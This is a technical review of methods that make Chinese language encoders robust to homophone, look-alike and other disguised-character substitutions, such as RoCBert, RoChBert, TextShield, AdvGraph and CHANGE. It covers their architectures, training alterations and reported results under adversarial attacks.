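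Some recent systems deliberately merge characters, then try to recover the lost information. *GUIDE* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a corrector for search queries on the Chinese video platform Kuaishou. Its encoder receives the same ID for all characters with the same pinyin, ignoring tone, and a decoder then works out the characters from context. A character with several readings gets the one most common in search logs. The team also tested a version that kept tones and one that merged sounds confused in regional accents, such as *z* and *zh*. Ignoring tone but keeping the other distinctions gave the best balance between missed errors and false corrections.

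Look-alikes are harder to merge because resemblance does not divide characters into separate groups. 日 looks like 目, and 目 looks like 且, but few people would confuse 日 with 且. Merging every similar pair therefore also merges dissimilar characters, and drawing boundaries to prevent this separates some look-alikes. In GUIDE, Yang and colleagues compared images of characters and merged those above a similarity threshold. On a public set of search queries, the version that merged only look-alikes had a recall of 82% but a precision of 8%, so nearly all its corrections were wrong. The homophone version had a recall of 52% and a precision of 41%.

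### Do encoders use the pinyin and images they receive?

Since concatenation provides only a cue, its value depends on how the model learns to use it. In *Investigating Glyph-Phonetic Information for Chinese Spell Checking*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2022) tested whether the character vectors of several models contain information about sound and shape. They froze the vectors and trained a small classifier, called a probe, to classify pairs of them. If the probe succeeds on new pairs, the vectors contain the relevant information.

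The probe for shape predicted whether one character contains another, as 称 contains 尔. It was right 75.5% of the time with ChineseBERT's vectors, 75.2% with those of BERT, which uses no images, and 48.5% with random vectors. BERT had apparently learned something about shape from text alone, perhaps because characters with a common component often have related meanings. ChineseBERT's images added nothing that this probe could detect. However, containment was only a stand-in for visual similarity, which Zhang and colleagues found hard to define.

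The sound probe classified whether two characters had the same pinyin, ignoring tone. It performed close to chance on the other models and clearly better on ChineseBERT. This is largely expected, since ChineseBERT takes pinyin as input, and it does not show whether later layers use the information.

In their second test, Zhang and colleagues took the errors for which a model preferred a wrong answer while the misspelled character was hidden, and counted how often it preferred the right answer once the character was visible. In one example, a writer has put 范蠡 where 范例 (example) belongs. If 蠡 is hidden, the context also allows 范围 (range). If the model can see 蠡 (*lǐ*), the character's sound points to 例 (*lì*).

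| Model | Before training on spelling correction | After |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 34.6% | 41.7% |
| ChineseBERT | 31.2% | 40.3% |
| REALISE | – | 78.1% |
| PLOME | – | 80.8% |

Zhang and colleagues estimated that guessing would give 15.6%. They had removed every error pair in the test from the training data, because a model could otherwise memorise the pairs. BERT scored 92.1% before they did this. In the stricter test, ChineseBERT gained no more than BERT from seeing the wrong character, although it also received the character's pinyin and image. REALISE and another spelling corrector, PLOME, gained far more. PLOME's pretraining included sentences in which confusable characters had replaced the right ones.

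ChineseBERT does much better in a different kind of test. *Exploring the Usage of Chinese Pinyin in Pretraining* (Wang, Xu and Shang, 2023) compared models on text in which 20% of the characters were replaced with ones that have the same or similar pronunciation. One such error turns 拨打电话 (dial a number) into 播打电话, which a voice assistant could take as a request to play something. The replacements came mostly from confusions in 8 million annotated speech recognition results.

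The study also introduced PmBERT, which adds a vector for each character's toneless pinyin to BERT's usual input. Pretraining usually hides a character and its pinyin together, but sometimes hides only one so that the model learns to predict it from the other. It also replaces some characters with homophones and trains the model to restore the originals. The table gives F1 scores.

| Dataset | BERT, clean | BERT, 20% noise | ChineseBERT, 20% noise | PmBERT, 20% noise |
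|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibo (named entities) | 64.5 | 49.5 | 57.0 | 55.4 |
| MSRA (named entities) | 95.1 | 71.6 | 91.1 | 91.9 |
| SMP2017 (user requests) | 95.2 | 80.6 | 87.5 | 88.2 |
| Toutiao (news topics) | 90.0 | 73.3 | 82.0 | 83.0 |
| Average | 86.2 | 68.7 | 79.4 | 79.6 |

PmBERT averaged 86.0 on clean text, so its robustness barely lowered its score there. Under noise, ChineseBERT scored within a fraction of a point of PmBERT, although its pretraining had not included homophone errors. This is hard to reconcile with the spelling test, in which ChineseBERT had no advantage over BERT. Perhaps a classifier can learn to connect a syllable directly with a topic or a name, whereas a corrector has to recover the exact character. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pinyin, because ChineseBERT also uses images of the characters and different pretraining data.

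When the same team added tone to PmBERT's pinyin, its average under noise fell from 79.6 to 74.6. A version with separate vectors for the initial, final and tone also averaged 74.6, even though *kē* and *kè* would share two of their three parts. The drop may therefore not be fully explained by the two syllables losing their shared pinyin term, as they would if every combination of syllable and tone had its own vector. ChineseBERT includes tone and scored 79.4, so tone does not harm every design equally.

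Adding pinyin to an already pretrained BERT helped less than pretraining with it. Three versions that added it afterwards averaged between 70.8 and 74.1 under noise. *A Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis Study for Chinese Spelling Check* reports that plain BERT had an F1 of 59.1 for correcting sentences with artificial errors. Adding pinyin vectors to the character vectors before encoding lowered this to 44.1, while encoding the pinyin separately and combining the results afterwards raised it to 63.4. The drop probably occurred because BERT's layers had learned to work with its original vectors and did not adapt well to the altered ones. Addition itself is unlikely to be the problem, since PmBERT also adds its vectors and ChineseBERT's fusion is a weighted sum.

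A further experiment with PmBERT suggests that the phonetic channel matters less when the classifier is trained on noisy text. With that training, BERT scored 93.1 and PmBERT 93.4 at 20% noise on SMP2017, up from 80.6 and 88.2 in the earlier comparison. The classifiers in the earlier comparison had probably been trained on clean text, though the paper does not say so. With half the characters replaced, PmBERT still had a clear lead, 90.7 against 78.9.

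## How are models trained to tolerate sound-alike and look-alike substitutions?

Training on altered text can provide some of the tolerance that pinyin and image inputs do not guarantee, as the PmBERT experiment with noisy training text indicated. Methods differ in how they alter the text and in whether they use it in pretraining or in fine-tuning, the further training on labelled examples that turns an encoder into a classifier. The main methods date from 2020 to 2024, but in January 2026 Wan and colleagues cited benchmarks on which large language models still struggled with sound-alike and look-alike substitutions and often fell back on memorised patterns.

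### TextShield and AdvGraph

In *TextShield*, Li, Du and colleagues (2020) trained a translation model to turn altered Chinese back into ordinary Chinese before it reaches the classifier. They generated 2 million pairs of altered and original sentences for each of two tasks, detecting abuse and detecting pornography. Half the pairs came from film comments and half from the toxic-content datasets.

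They altered the sentences in six ways: inserting a meaningless character, converting a word to pinyin (sometimes with a typing error, as in *zhi zhnag*), splitting characters, switching from simplified to traditional forms, substituting look-alikes, and substituting homophones. Over 98% of the real attack examples they studied fitted one of these types.

The repaired text goes to a classifier that receives three vectors for each character. One represents the character's identity, one its image and one its pronunciation. To get the phonetic vectors, Li and colleagues converted the text to pinyin and learned a vector for each syllable from its neighbours, so 色 and 涩, both *sè*, share one. They tried joining the three vectors at the start, and also processing each kind in its own small network before joining them.

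In one example, a reviewer calls a novelist an idiot and the novel rubbish, but writes 智障 (idiot) as 智樟 and 垃圾 (rubbish) as 垃极, and adds a stray letter t. These changes moved an ordinary classifier's output from 98.3% toxic to 71.3% normal. The translator restored "idiot" and deleted the t but missed 垃极, and the score after translation was 74.2% toxic. The full system, with all three vectors, gave 98.2% toxic.

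TextShield's translator can be placed in front of any trained classifier without retraining it. The three-vector part requires training a new classifier, because the network that processes the images is trained together with the classifier. Li and colleagues nevertheless present TextShield as a defence that requires no retraining of the classifier.

In *Enhancing Model Robustness by Incorporating Adversarial Knowledge into Semantic Representation* (2021), four of the TextShield researchers and two colleagues dropped the translator. Their defence, AdvGraph, uses a graph whose nodes are 3,000 common characters and whose edges join characters that sound or look alike.

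For sound, the rule is that the two pinyin spellings must be identical or differ by one deleted letter. This links *zhi* with *zi* and *sheng* with *shen*, pairs that many speakers confuse, but it also links *lan* with *an*. For shape, the team trained a network on 10,000 hand-labelled triplets, each with a character *x*, a look-alike *x*⁺ and a dissimilar character *x*⁻. The error for one triplet is

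max(0, ‖*h*(*x*) − *h*(*x*⁺)‖² − ‖*h*(*x*) − *h*(*x*⁻)‖² + α)

where *h* is the network's vector for a character's image. The error is zero only when the look-alike is closer than the dissimilar character by at least the margin α. The team then joined each character to its ten nearest neighbours.

The node2vec method turns each character in the graph into a vector. It samples the characters around each one, both nearby and along longer paths, and learns vectors that predict which characters occur in each other's surroundings. Characters that share many neighbours end up with similar vectors even if no edge joins them. For example, spam advertisements often use 崴 for 微, the first character of WeChat's Chinese name, but the graph has no edge between them. This is probably because 崴 is usually pronounced *wǎi*, and changing *wai* to *wei* means replacing a letter instead of deleting one. Paths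 through other characters can still make their vectors similar.

The same property has a drawback, because a path also links the two ends of a chain of look-alikes such as 日, 目 and 且, even though the characters at those ends look different.

AdvGraph's classifier processes the graph vectors and ordinary character vectors in separate networks and joins the results. The team generated no altered sentences for training, so the classifier's only prior information about substitutions comes from the graph, which the team had to build only once for all tasks.

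### RoCBert's nine alterations

Su and colleagues gave RoCBert pinyin and image inputs and pretrained it on altered sentences. They objected to correcting the text before classifying it because a small mistake by the corrector can affect the classifier unpredictably. They also thought fine-tuning was too late to introduce altered text, since labelled data are scarce and there are many possible alterations.

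Their program alters text in nine ways. The first five apply to Chinese characters and the other four to any symbol. The examples come from the Kobe sentence.

| Alteration | What the program does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Homophone | Picks a random character with the same pinyin, ignoring tone; for characters with several readings, considers the two most common | 科比 → 克比 |
| Look-alike | Picks a character from a table of similar shapes | 科比 → 科此 |
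| Split | Looks up the parts in a dictionary of 17,803 splittings | 科比 → 禾斗匕匕 |
| Synonym | Replaces a noun or adjective with a word whose similarity score exceeds 0.75 | 科比 → 我科, a nickname |
| Pinyin | Writes the character in Latin letters without tone | 科比 → kebi |
| Similar symbol | Replaces a symbol with another that looks like it | kebi → keb1 |
| Insertion | Adds a random vocabulary entry before or after | 精神 → 精神九 |
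| Swap | Exchanges neighbours | 学习 → 习学 |
| Deletion | Removes the character | 精神 → 神 |

The program has to decide how many characters to change, which ones, and how often to change each. If *n* is the length of the sentence, the number of characters is

γ = min(max(int(ε), 1), *n*), with ε ~ *N*(max(1, 0.15*n*), 1)

Here ε is a random number from a normal distribution with a mean of 15% of the sentence's length and a standard deviation of 1, and int rounds it to the nearest whole number. Su and colleagues chose 15% by manual annotation as the highest rate that did not hurt human reading. They call γ the attack ratio, although it is the number of characters changed. The outer functions keep γ between 1 and the length of the sentence.

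Take a review with 20 characters: 这家酒店的房间很干净而且早餐也非常的好吃 ("This hotel's rooms are very clean and the breakfast is very tasty too"). The mean of ε is 3, which gives these probabilities:

| Characters changed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 7% | 24% | 38% | 24% | 6% | 1% |

To choose the characters, the program deletes each word in turn and measures how much this raises the error of a Chinese language model. If *L*(*w*) is the rise for word *w*, and *w* has |*w*| characters, each of them has the selection probability

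*p* = exp(*L*(*w*)) / (|*w*| × Σ exp(*L*(*w*ⱼ)))

where the sum covers all the words in the sentence. Suppose that the review has twelve words, that deleting 好吃 (tasty) raises the error by 2, and that deleting any other word leaves it unchanged. Since e² is about 7.4, the sum is 18.4. Then 吃 has a probability of 7.4 / (2 × 18.4), or 20%, and 房, in the word for room, has one of 2.7%.

This only roughly imitates an evader who disguises the important words, because a word can be informative to a general language model but have little effect on an abuse filter. Pretraining takes place before any such filter exists, so Su and colleagues had none to consult.

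The program can also make several changes to a selected character, each applied to the result of the last. The probability of exactly *k* changes is

P(*k*) = *q*(1 − *q*)ᵏ⁻¹, with *q* = 0.7

Each selected character therefore has a 70% chance of changing once, 21% of changing twice, 6.3% of changing three times and 2.7% of changing more than three times. If the program selects three characters, the chance that at least one changes more than once is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

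In the hotel review, it might select 净, 餐 and 吃. It could then replace 净 (*jìng*) with its homophone 静 and split 吃 into 口 and 乞. 餐 changes twice, first to *can* and then to cαn, with a Greek alpha. The result is 这家酒店的房间很干静而且早cαn也非常的好口乞, which a Chinese reader can still make out. Su and colleagues write that no earlier research had considered such combinations.

### How RoCBert represents sound and shape

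For a Chinese character, RoCBert's phonetic vector is the sum of learned vectors for the letters in its pinyin:

*p*(科) = *p*(k) + *p*(e)

科 (kē) and 克 (kè) have identical phonetic vectors because tone isn't encoded. Each pinyin letter also has the same vector when it appears in the text itself, so if a writer replaces 科 with "ke", the phonetic vectors for "k" and "e" add up to the one for 科.

RoCBert's sum of letter vectors discards the letters' order, so *an* and *na* get the same phonetic vector. Su and colleagues argue that the letters alone usually identify one of the roughly 400 syllables, but this understates the number of exceptions. Syllables that differ only in ending in -*ou* or -*uo* have the same letters, so 狗 (*gǒu*, dog) and 国 (*guó*, country) share a phonetic vector, as do 手 (*shǒu*, hand) and 说 (*shuō*, speak). The convolution in ChineseBERT avoids most such collisions because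 it processes neighbouring letters in pairs. The collisions probably do RoCBert only limited harm, since the characters still have different token embeddings and images.

For shape, the model uses a 32×32 image of each character in SimSun, a common screen font. ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network with 18 layers, converts the image *I* into a list of numbers, and a learned matrix *M* adapts the list to the encoder:

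*v* = LayerNorm(*M*ᵀ ResNet18(*I*))

LayerNorm rescales the result. Su and colleagues froze ResNet-18, so training changed only *M*. Before the main pretraining, they trained *M* separately to bring each character's vector close to that of a look-alike, a similar symbol or its own split form, and to move it away from the vectors of other characters.

For a split character, the target is the sum of its parts, so *v*(科) should be close to *v*(禾) + *v*(斗). ChineseBERT's fusion formula has no equivalent. The additive target helps only with representing shape. 禾 and 斗 still occupy separate positions in the sentence, and later layers have to link them.

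ChineseBERT combines its three vectors at the input with the same weights in every sentence. Su and colleagues instead insert sound and shape in a single layer inside the encoder. If *h* is the vector that a position has reached by then, the layer replaces it with

(*w*₁*h* + *w*₂*p* + *w*₃*v*) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + *w*₃)

The model computes *w*₁ from *h* alone, *w*₂ from *h* and *p*, and *w*₃ from *h* and *v*. Because *h* contains information about the neighbouring characters from earlier mixing, the model can in principle give more weight to pinyin where a character does not fit its surroundings. The insertion happens in layer 1 of the base model and layer 3 of the large one, counting from 0. Inserting earlier would leave no context for computing the weights, and inserting later would leave fewer layers to use the result.

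The public version of RoCBert seems to work differently from the one in the paper. The documentation for Hugging Face's *Transformers*, the most widely used software library for running such models, lists a default vocabulary of 910 pronunciations, which suggests one vector for each pronunciation instead of a sum of letters. Hugging Face's settings for the published weights also switch on "concat_input", which joins the word, shape and pronunciation vectors end to end, according to the documentation of MindNLP, another library. This resembles ChineseBERT's fusion more than the one-layer insertion. Researchers who download the model may therefore be testing a different design from the paper's.

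### Pulling a sentence and its altered copy together

During pretraining, RoCBert processes a batch of sentences along with an altered copy of each. Contrastive pretraining rewards it for giving a sentence and its copy similar vectors, and for keeping different sentences apart. For sentence *s*ᵢ with altered copy *s*̃ᵢ, the loss (the error that training reduces) is

*L*(*i*) = −log [ exp(sim(*s*ᵢ, *s*̃ᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(*s*ᵢ, *s*ⱼ)/τ) ]

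Here sim is the cosine similarity of the two sentence vectors, the sum covers the unaltered sentences in the batch, and τ is a constant called the temperature. Su and colleagues set τ to 0.01, so small differences in similarity change the loss a lot. In the formula as printed, the sum includes the comparison of *s*ᵢ with itself, which has a similarity of 1. If the copy reaches a similarity of 0.90 and no other sentence comes close, the loss is (1 − 0.90)/0.01 = 10, and at 0.95 it falls to 5.

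Other sentences barely affect this version of the loss unless their similarity to *s*ᵢ is very high. Most contrastive methods put the altered copy in the sum instead of the original, so the other sentences have more effect on the loss. The printed formula may therefore contain an error.

Unlike ChineseBERT's pretraining, the contrastive loss encourages later layers to discard the difference between a character and its homophone. However, the sentence vectors only have to be similar, not identical.

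This method assumes that the altered sentence keeps its meaning, and Su and colleagues limit synonyms to nouns and adjectives for that reason. But the program can delete any character, including the 不 (not) in 不好吃, which turns "not tasty" into "tasty". It also ignores tone when it picks homophones, so it can replace 买 (*mǎi*, buy) with 卖 (*mài*, sell). In such cases, the contrastive loss trains the encoder to represent opposite statements similarly. These cases are probably a small share of the training data, and pretraining includes a second task that depends on exact characters.

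In that exercise, which is standard for BERT, the model predicts hidden words and characters. This teaches it what individual characters mean in context, while the contrastive loss concerns the whole sentence. The two losses have equal weight in the total.

Su and colleagues trained their models on 2 terabytes of text from a news collection, Chinese Wikipedia and the web archive Common Crawl. The vocabulary had 16,224 entries, of which 14,642 were Chinese characters. The base model has 12 layers and was trained for 600,000 steps, with about 4,000 sentences in each. The large model has 48 layers and was trained for 500,000 steps, with twice as many sentences in each. They used 64 Nvidia V100 graphics processors.

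### RoChBert: preparing BERT during fine-tuning

*RoChBert* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022), which is distinct from the similarly named RoCBert, avoids pretraining a model from scratch. Zhang, Li and colleagues thought that the robustness RoCBert acquires in pretraining might not survive fine-tuning, and that training ChineseBERT from scratch took too much computation. Their method takes an already pretrained BERT and adds a graph of similar characters and a set of altered texts while fine-tuning it for a particular task.

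The graph is a larger version of AdvGraph, and the two teams share four researchers. Zhang and colleagues wanted to cover more characters and fix a weakness in how the older graph measured shape. AdvGraph's image network rated 微 and 徵 as similar because both have a left, middle and right part, but it rated 微 and 薇 as dissimilar, although 薇 is 微 with an extra component on top. The extra component moves everything else down the image, so few pixels match.

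They therefore also compared stroke codes, which list a character's strokes in writing order, using one digit for each type of stroke. The character 薇 consists of three strokes at the top followed by the thirteen strokes of 微, so its code contains the code for 微 unbroken. The similarity score combines the longest shared stretch of code with the distance between the image vectors. They took candidate pairs from AdvGraph and two other methods for finding confusable characters, and added an edge between two characters if the pair's score passed a threshold.

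The finished graph has 7,707 characters and 109,706 edges, an average of 28 neighbours per character. Zhang and colleagues count 32,894 edges for similar sound and 81,108 for similar shape. These add up to 4,296 more than the total, presumably because some pairs, such as 微 and 薇, both sound and look alike.

Zhang and colleagues then ran node2vec, as AdvGraph's designers had. The resulting vectors can encode that 薇 is close to 微, but unlike ChineseBERT, they do not represent sound and shape separately. The team froze the vectors so that later training could not mix this information with the characters' meanings.

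For a text *x* with *l* characters, RoChBert combines the two sources as follows:

*H*₁ = BERT(*x*), one vector per position

*H*₂ = graph vectors of *x*, one per position

*H*₃ = *W*ᵀ *T*₁(*H*₂) + *b*, one vector for the whole text

*H*₄ = *T*₂([*H*₁ ; *H*₃]), with *H*₃ repeated *l* times

*T*₁ and *T*₂ are Transformer layers like those in BERT, and *W* and *b* belong to a linear layer. *T*₁ mixes the graph vectors. The linear layer then condenses the whole sequence into one vector the same size as BERT's, and the model attaches a copy to every position in BERT's output. *T*₂ mixes the combined vectors and passes the result to the classifier.

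Zhang and colleagues condense the sequence into a summary of the whole text because the graph vectors have gaps, and a summary is less sensitive to them than a direct match between positions. The graph omits Latin letters, digits, punctuation, rare characters and characters that resemble no others. If a writer replaces 科比 with "kebi", for example, the graph has no vectors for the replacement.

RoChBert needs no new pretraining because it adds sound and shape information only after BERT's last layer, as Glyce did with images, so BERT's input stays the same. This avoids the problems that pinyin caused in spelling correction when it was added to the input of an already pretrained BERT. The node2vec vectors are computed beforehand, while fine-tuning trains the new layers and adapts BERT to the task. RoChBert shares Glyce's drawback that the added information is combined with the text only after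 BERT has processed it.

### Keeping the intermediate texts

Zhang and colleagues train RoChBert on altered text using a modified form of adversarial training. Adversarial training usually means attacking a classifier and adding the successful attacks to the training data with their correct labels. An attack normally takes several steps, each changing another word and lowering the classifier's confidence, until the prediction flips. Ordinary adversarial training keeps only the final text, but Zhang and colleagues also keep the intermediate texts.

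Suppose a classifier is 98% confident that a hotel review is positive. An attack disguises 好吃 (tasty), and the confidence falls to 85%. Disguising 干净 (clean) as well lowers it to 62%, and disguising 非常 (very) lowers it to 41%, so the prediction changes to negative. The usual method would add only the final text to the training data, while RoChBert's adds all three versions, each labelled "positive".

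The procedure runs through the training set:

1. Skip any text that the classifier already gets wrong.
2. Attack the text, saving every altered version.
3. If the prediction flips within the permitted modification rate, add all the saved versions to a new dataset. Otherwise discard them.
4. Stop when the new dataset is larger than the original training set, and add the original texts to it.

The attack can be any query attack. Zhang and colleagues adapted two from English, PWWS and TextBugger, and added one that picks words at random. TextBugger ranks words by removing them in turn, and PWWS also considers how much the best replacement would lower the model's confidence. All three choose from up to 40 candidate replacements per word, made from characters with similar sounds or shapes. Zhang and colleagues used the same kinds of replacement in training and testing.

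Keeping the intermediate texts reduces the number of attacks that the method needs. ChnSentiCorp has 9,600 training texts with an average length of 108 characters. At the permitted modification rate of 45%, one attack could produce about 49 versions of a text, so about 200 attacks would fill the new dataset. In practice, attacks succeed after far fewer changes, so Zhang and colleagues used between 1,588 and 2,438 of the training texts (17% to 25%), depending on the attack.

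The paper describes its method as inspired by curriculum learning, in which a model trains on easy examples before harder ones. The intermediate texts are easier than the final ones, but the published procedure puts them all into one dataset without specifying an order. The benefit of the intermediate texts could come simply from having more altered text.

Zhang and colleagues permitted a rate of 45% for two of their four datasets and mostly 30% for the others. They note that a lower limit gives better texts and lowers clean accuracy less, while a higher one saves computation. Su and colleagues found that people could read comfortably only up to 15%, a third of the highest rate permitted here, so some of the training texts may be hard to read. Many attacks, however, succeed well before they reach the limit.

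Zhang and colleagues trained RoChBert only on substitutions by sound and shape. They left out character splitting and inserted symbols because they considered simple rules enough to filter them. This seems too optimistic for splitting. A rule that joins 女 and 子 into 好 (good) would repair some disguised texts, but 女子 is also an ordinary word for a woman. The rule would have to decide from context which one the writer meant, which is the problem the model is supposed to solve.

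RoChBert also moves some of the work from pretraining to each new task. Su and colleagues generated RoCBert's altered text once, for pretraining, but a developer who uses RoChBert has to attack a classifier and build a new dataset for every task. This still takes much less computing power than pretraining.

### CHANGE: offering the model possible originals

*Enhance Robustness of Language Models Against Variation Attack through Graph Integration* (Xiong, Qing and colleagues, 2024) presents CHANGE, a method that looks up a suspicious character's neighbours in a character graph and adds them to the text, so the model can consider them as possible originals. AdvGraph and RoChBert instead turn the graph into vectors, which no longer identify the individual neighbours.

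Each edge in the graph has a label for the type of change: same pinyin, similar shape, or character replaced by pinyin. A plus sign, for example, connects to 加 (*jiā*, add) by sound and to 十 (ten) by shape. Spammers use such symbols in messages that ask readers to add the sender on WeChat.

CHANGE processes a sentence in three steps. First, a language model estimates each character's probability in context, and CHANGE marks the least probable share of them as suspicious. In 您有筷递超时未取 ("You have an uncollected parcel"), the writer replaced 快 (*kuài*, fast) with 筷 (chopstick), which makes little sense next to 递 (deliver).

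Second, the method looks up candidates for 筷 and appends them to the sentence. They might include 快 and 块, which are both pronounced *kuài*. It puts each candidate between two special markers that identify the type of change.

Third, a mask restricts which characters can exchange information inside the model. Those in the original sentence interact as usual, but an appended candidate can interact only with the character it might replace, so 快 and 块 can directly affect only 筷. The model can then use the surrounding characters to judge which candidate fits and include some of that candidate's meaning in the vector for 筷.

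The mask matters because the appendix can become long. If the method marks three characters in a 20-character sentence and finds five candidates for each, it adds 15 characters and 30 markers. Without the mask, all 45 units would interact with the sentence, even though most of the candidates are wrong.

TextShield also tries to recover the original text, but its translator produces only one version before classification. CHANGE keeps several candidate characters and leaves the choice to the model's later layers. It also gives an ordinary BERT information about sound and shape without a phonetic or glyph channel, because BERT already has vectors for the candidates. CHANGE can fail at the first step, detecting the substitution. A homophone that produces another sensible word, such as 权力 (power) for 权利 (rights), may be probable enough to go undetected, in which case the method offers no candidates.

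Xiong and colleagues found that fine-tuning did not teach a model to use the candidates accurately enough, so they added a short round of pretraining. They altered clean text with the graph, which told them what had changed and how, and trained the model on three tasks:

- **Finding altered characters.** For each position, the model estimates the probability *p* that someone has changed the character. With *y* = 1 for a changed character and 0 for an unchanged one, the loss is the average of −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)].
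- **Identifying the type of change.** The method hides some of the markers, and the model predicts whether the connection is one of sound, shape or pinyin.
- **Restoring hidden characters.** The method hides some characters in the connections between originals and substitutes, and the model predicts them from the other character, the type of change and the sentence.

The training texts include false candidates as well as the true original, so the model has to learn to tell them apart.

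This round used 13 gigabytes of text and ran for 100,000 steps of 64 examples, or 6.4 million examples in total, compared with about 2.4 billion for RoCBert's base model. Xiong and colleagues report that ten hours of training on eight V100 processors were enough. However, CHANGE starts from a model that someone else has already pretrained, and its total excludes that earlier training. Xiong and colleagues extended three models in this way, including RoCBert, so the two methods can work together.

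### Training perturbations compared

The table includes ChineseBERT and PmBERT for comparison. "Altered text" means text that the developers deliberately altered, and excludes disguised words already in their data.

| Model | Sound and shape information | Altered text in training | Stage of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChineseBERT | Pinyin with tone; images in three fonts | Random wrong characters, as in BERT | Pretraining from random weights |
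| PmBERT | Pinyin without tone | Homophones | Pretraining |
| TextShield | Vectors for pinyin syllables and images | Insertions, pinyin, splits, traditional forms, look-alikes, homophones | Training of a separate translator |
| AdvGraph | Vectors from a graph of 3,000 characters | None | Graph vectors prepared in advance; classifier trained from scratch |
| RoCBert | Sum of pinyin letters; one image | Nine types, singly or in chains | Pretraining |
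| RoChBert | Vectors from a graph of 7,707 characters | Homophones and look-alikes, including intermediate texts | Fine-tuning |
| CHANGE | Candidate characters from a labelled graph | Homophones, look-alikes, pinyin | Short additional pretraining, then fine-tuning with candidates |

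## How large are the reported gains, and what produces them?

In their developers' tests, RoCBert, RoChBert and CHANGE all did better on altered text than ordinary encoders. The size of the gain varies greatly with the task and the comparison model. All three methods combine information about sound and shape with training on altered text, so a higher score alone is not enough to tell which of the two helped.

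### RoCBert on five tasks

Su and colleagues tested RoCBert on review sentiment (ChnSentiCorp), news headline topics (TNEWS), question matching (AFQMC), keywords of scientific abstracts (CSL) and inference between sentences (CMNLI). They fine-tuned each model on clean text and then ran three attacks, each changing at most 20% of the text. ADV is the program that altered RoCBert's pretraining text. TextFooler, originally written for English, replaces important words with words of similar meaning. Argot also targets important words but tailors its replacements to Chinese, and it generally did the most damage.

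The table gives accuracy on clean text and under Argot for the base versions.

| Task | Training examples | BERT | ChineseBERT | RoCBert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChnSentiCorp | 2,000 | 91.16 → 46.65 | 91.01 → 47.78 | 91.45 → 68.40 |
| TNEWS | 50,000 | 56.84 → 40.18 | 57.65 → 50.27 | 58.64 → 52.21 |
| AFQMC | 34,000 | 74.07 → 51.24 | 73.77 → 52.41 | 75.48 → 62.16 |
| CSL | 20,000 | 81.83 → 52.40 | 81.77 → 53.79 | 83.83 → 63.07 |
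| CMNLI | 390,000 | 80.53 → 45.52 | 81.42 → 47.15 | 81.27 → 55.17 |

On ChnSentiCorp, these scores imply that Argot fooled BERT on 49% of the reviews it had originally classified correctly, ChineseBERT on 47.5% and RoCBert on 25%. On TNEWS, the figures are 29%, 13% and 11%. RoCBert's 21-point lead over ChineseBERT on ChnSentiCorp is unusually large. On the other four tasks, it led the best rival by 1 to 10 points across the three attacks.

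Su and colleagues write that ChineseBERT came second under the various attacks because it also uses sound and shape. It did come second on every task under Argot, but on CSL it beat the next model by only 0.13 points. On the same task it came fourth of six under ADV and fifth under TextFooler.

On ChnSentiCorp, the large version of MacBERT, a BERT variant without sound or shape inputs, scored 45.75% under the TextFooler attack, while the base version scored 63.18%. RoCBert improved with size, from 83.11% to 85.74%.

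### Why the pattern differs by task

ChineseBERT beat BERT by 10 points on TNEWS under Argot and by between 1 and 2 points on the other tasks. RoCBert's additional gain over ChineseBERT was small on TNEWS and large on the other tasks. Su and colleagues note that one word often decides whether a review is positive, whereas a headline usually contains several clues to its topic. They use this to explain why ADV does little harm on some tasks, and it also fits the small losses on TNEWS under Argot.

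Length probably matters too. A 20% cap allows about four changes in a typical headline but more than twenty in an average ChnSentiCorp review, so an attacker can disguise most of the review's opinion words. RoCBert also has less room to improve on the headlines, where ChineseBERT loses only 7 points.

None of this explains why ChineseBERT did so well on TNEWS. With 50,000 headlines to learn from, the classifier may have linked syllables directly with topics, as may also have happened in the PmBERT comparison. AFQMC requires comparing two questions, so syllables are less directly linked to the label, which might explain why ChineseBERT gained so little there.

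The TextFooler results make this explanation doubtful. TextFooler replaces words with synonyms, against which pinyin and images should be of little use. Yet on TNEWS under TextFooler, ChineseBERT scored 51.01% and BERT 42.05%, a gap almost as large as under Argot. On ChnSentiCorp, ChineseBERT's advantage was larger under TextFooler (3.4 points) than under Argot (1.1 points). Something other than recognising the original sound or shape must account for much of its advantage.

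Pretraining could explain some of the gains, because the models differ in far more than their inputs. RoCBert was trained on well over a hundred times as much text as ChineseBERT, including web pages with natural typing errors and disguised words. Its pretraining also included synonyms, which probably explain its 17-point lead over ChineseBERT under TextFooler on ChnSentiCorp better than its phonetic and glyph channels do. The extra text did not make RoCBert much better on clean data, where the two models scored within about two points of each other on every task. Comparing finished models cannot separate the effects of the amount of text, the alterations, and the channels.

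### A second measurement of RoCBert's lead

Xiong and colleagues used RoCBert as a baseline for CHANGE and attacked it with Argot on two of the same datasets. They measured macro-F1, the average F1 score across classes, instead of accuracy. BERT-wwm is a BERT model trained with whole-word masking.

| Dataset, under Argot | Measured by | BERT-wwm | MacBERT | RoCBert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TNEWS | Su and colleagues | 40.76 | 41.94 | 52.21 |
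| | Xiong and colleagues | 49.63 | 51.54 | 51.83 |
| AFQMC | Su and colleagues | 51.05 | 50.78 | 62.16 |
| | Xiong and colleagues | 59.43 | 61.50 | 62.07 |

RoCBert's scores in the two studies nearly match, which may be a coincidence because the studies used different metrics. But the ordinary models scored 8 to 11 points higher in the second study, and RoCBert's lead over MacBERT shrank from more than 10 points to 0.3 on TNEWS and 0.6 on AFQMC.

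The metric is unlikely to explain this. Xiong and colleagues' F1 scores on clean text are 2 to 6 points lower than the accuracies in the RoCBert paper, so a change of metric alone should have lowered the scores under attack as well. Xiong and colleagues' attack was probably weaker, since BERT-wwm lost 17 points on TNEWS in the RoCBert paper and 4.4 in their study. RoCBert also lost 4.4 points in their study, so it was no more robust than BERT-wwm on headlines, although its clean score was higher. Xiong and colleagues do not state how many characters Argot could change or whether they ran it separately against each model.

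This suggests that the 10-point lead on these two tasks depends on how researchers run the attack, although it is not a strict replication. Xiong and colleagues did not test ChnSentiCorp, where RoCBert's lead was largest. The RoCBert weights and pretraining code are public, so others could repeat that test.

### What removing one part at a time shows

Su and colleagues also pretrained smaller-scale versions of RoCBert, each with one part missing or changed. All were trained for one pass over a million texts, which removes differences in data. The table shows their accuracy on TNEWS, with the points lost between clean text and Argot in the last column.

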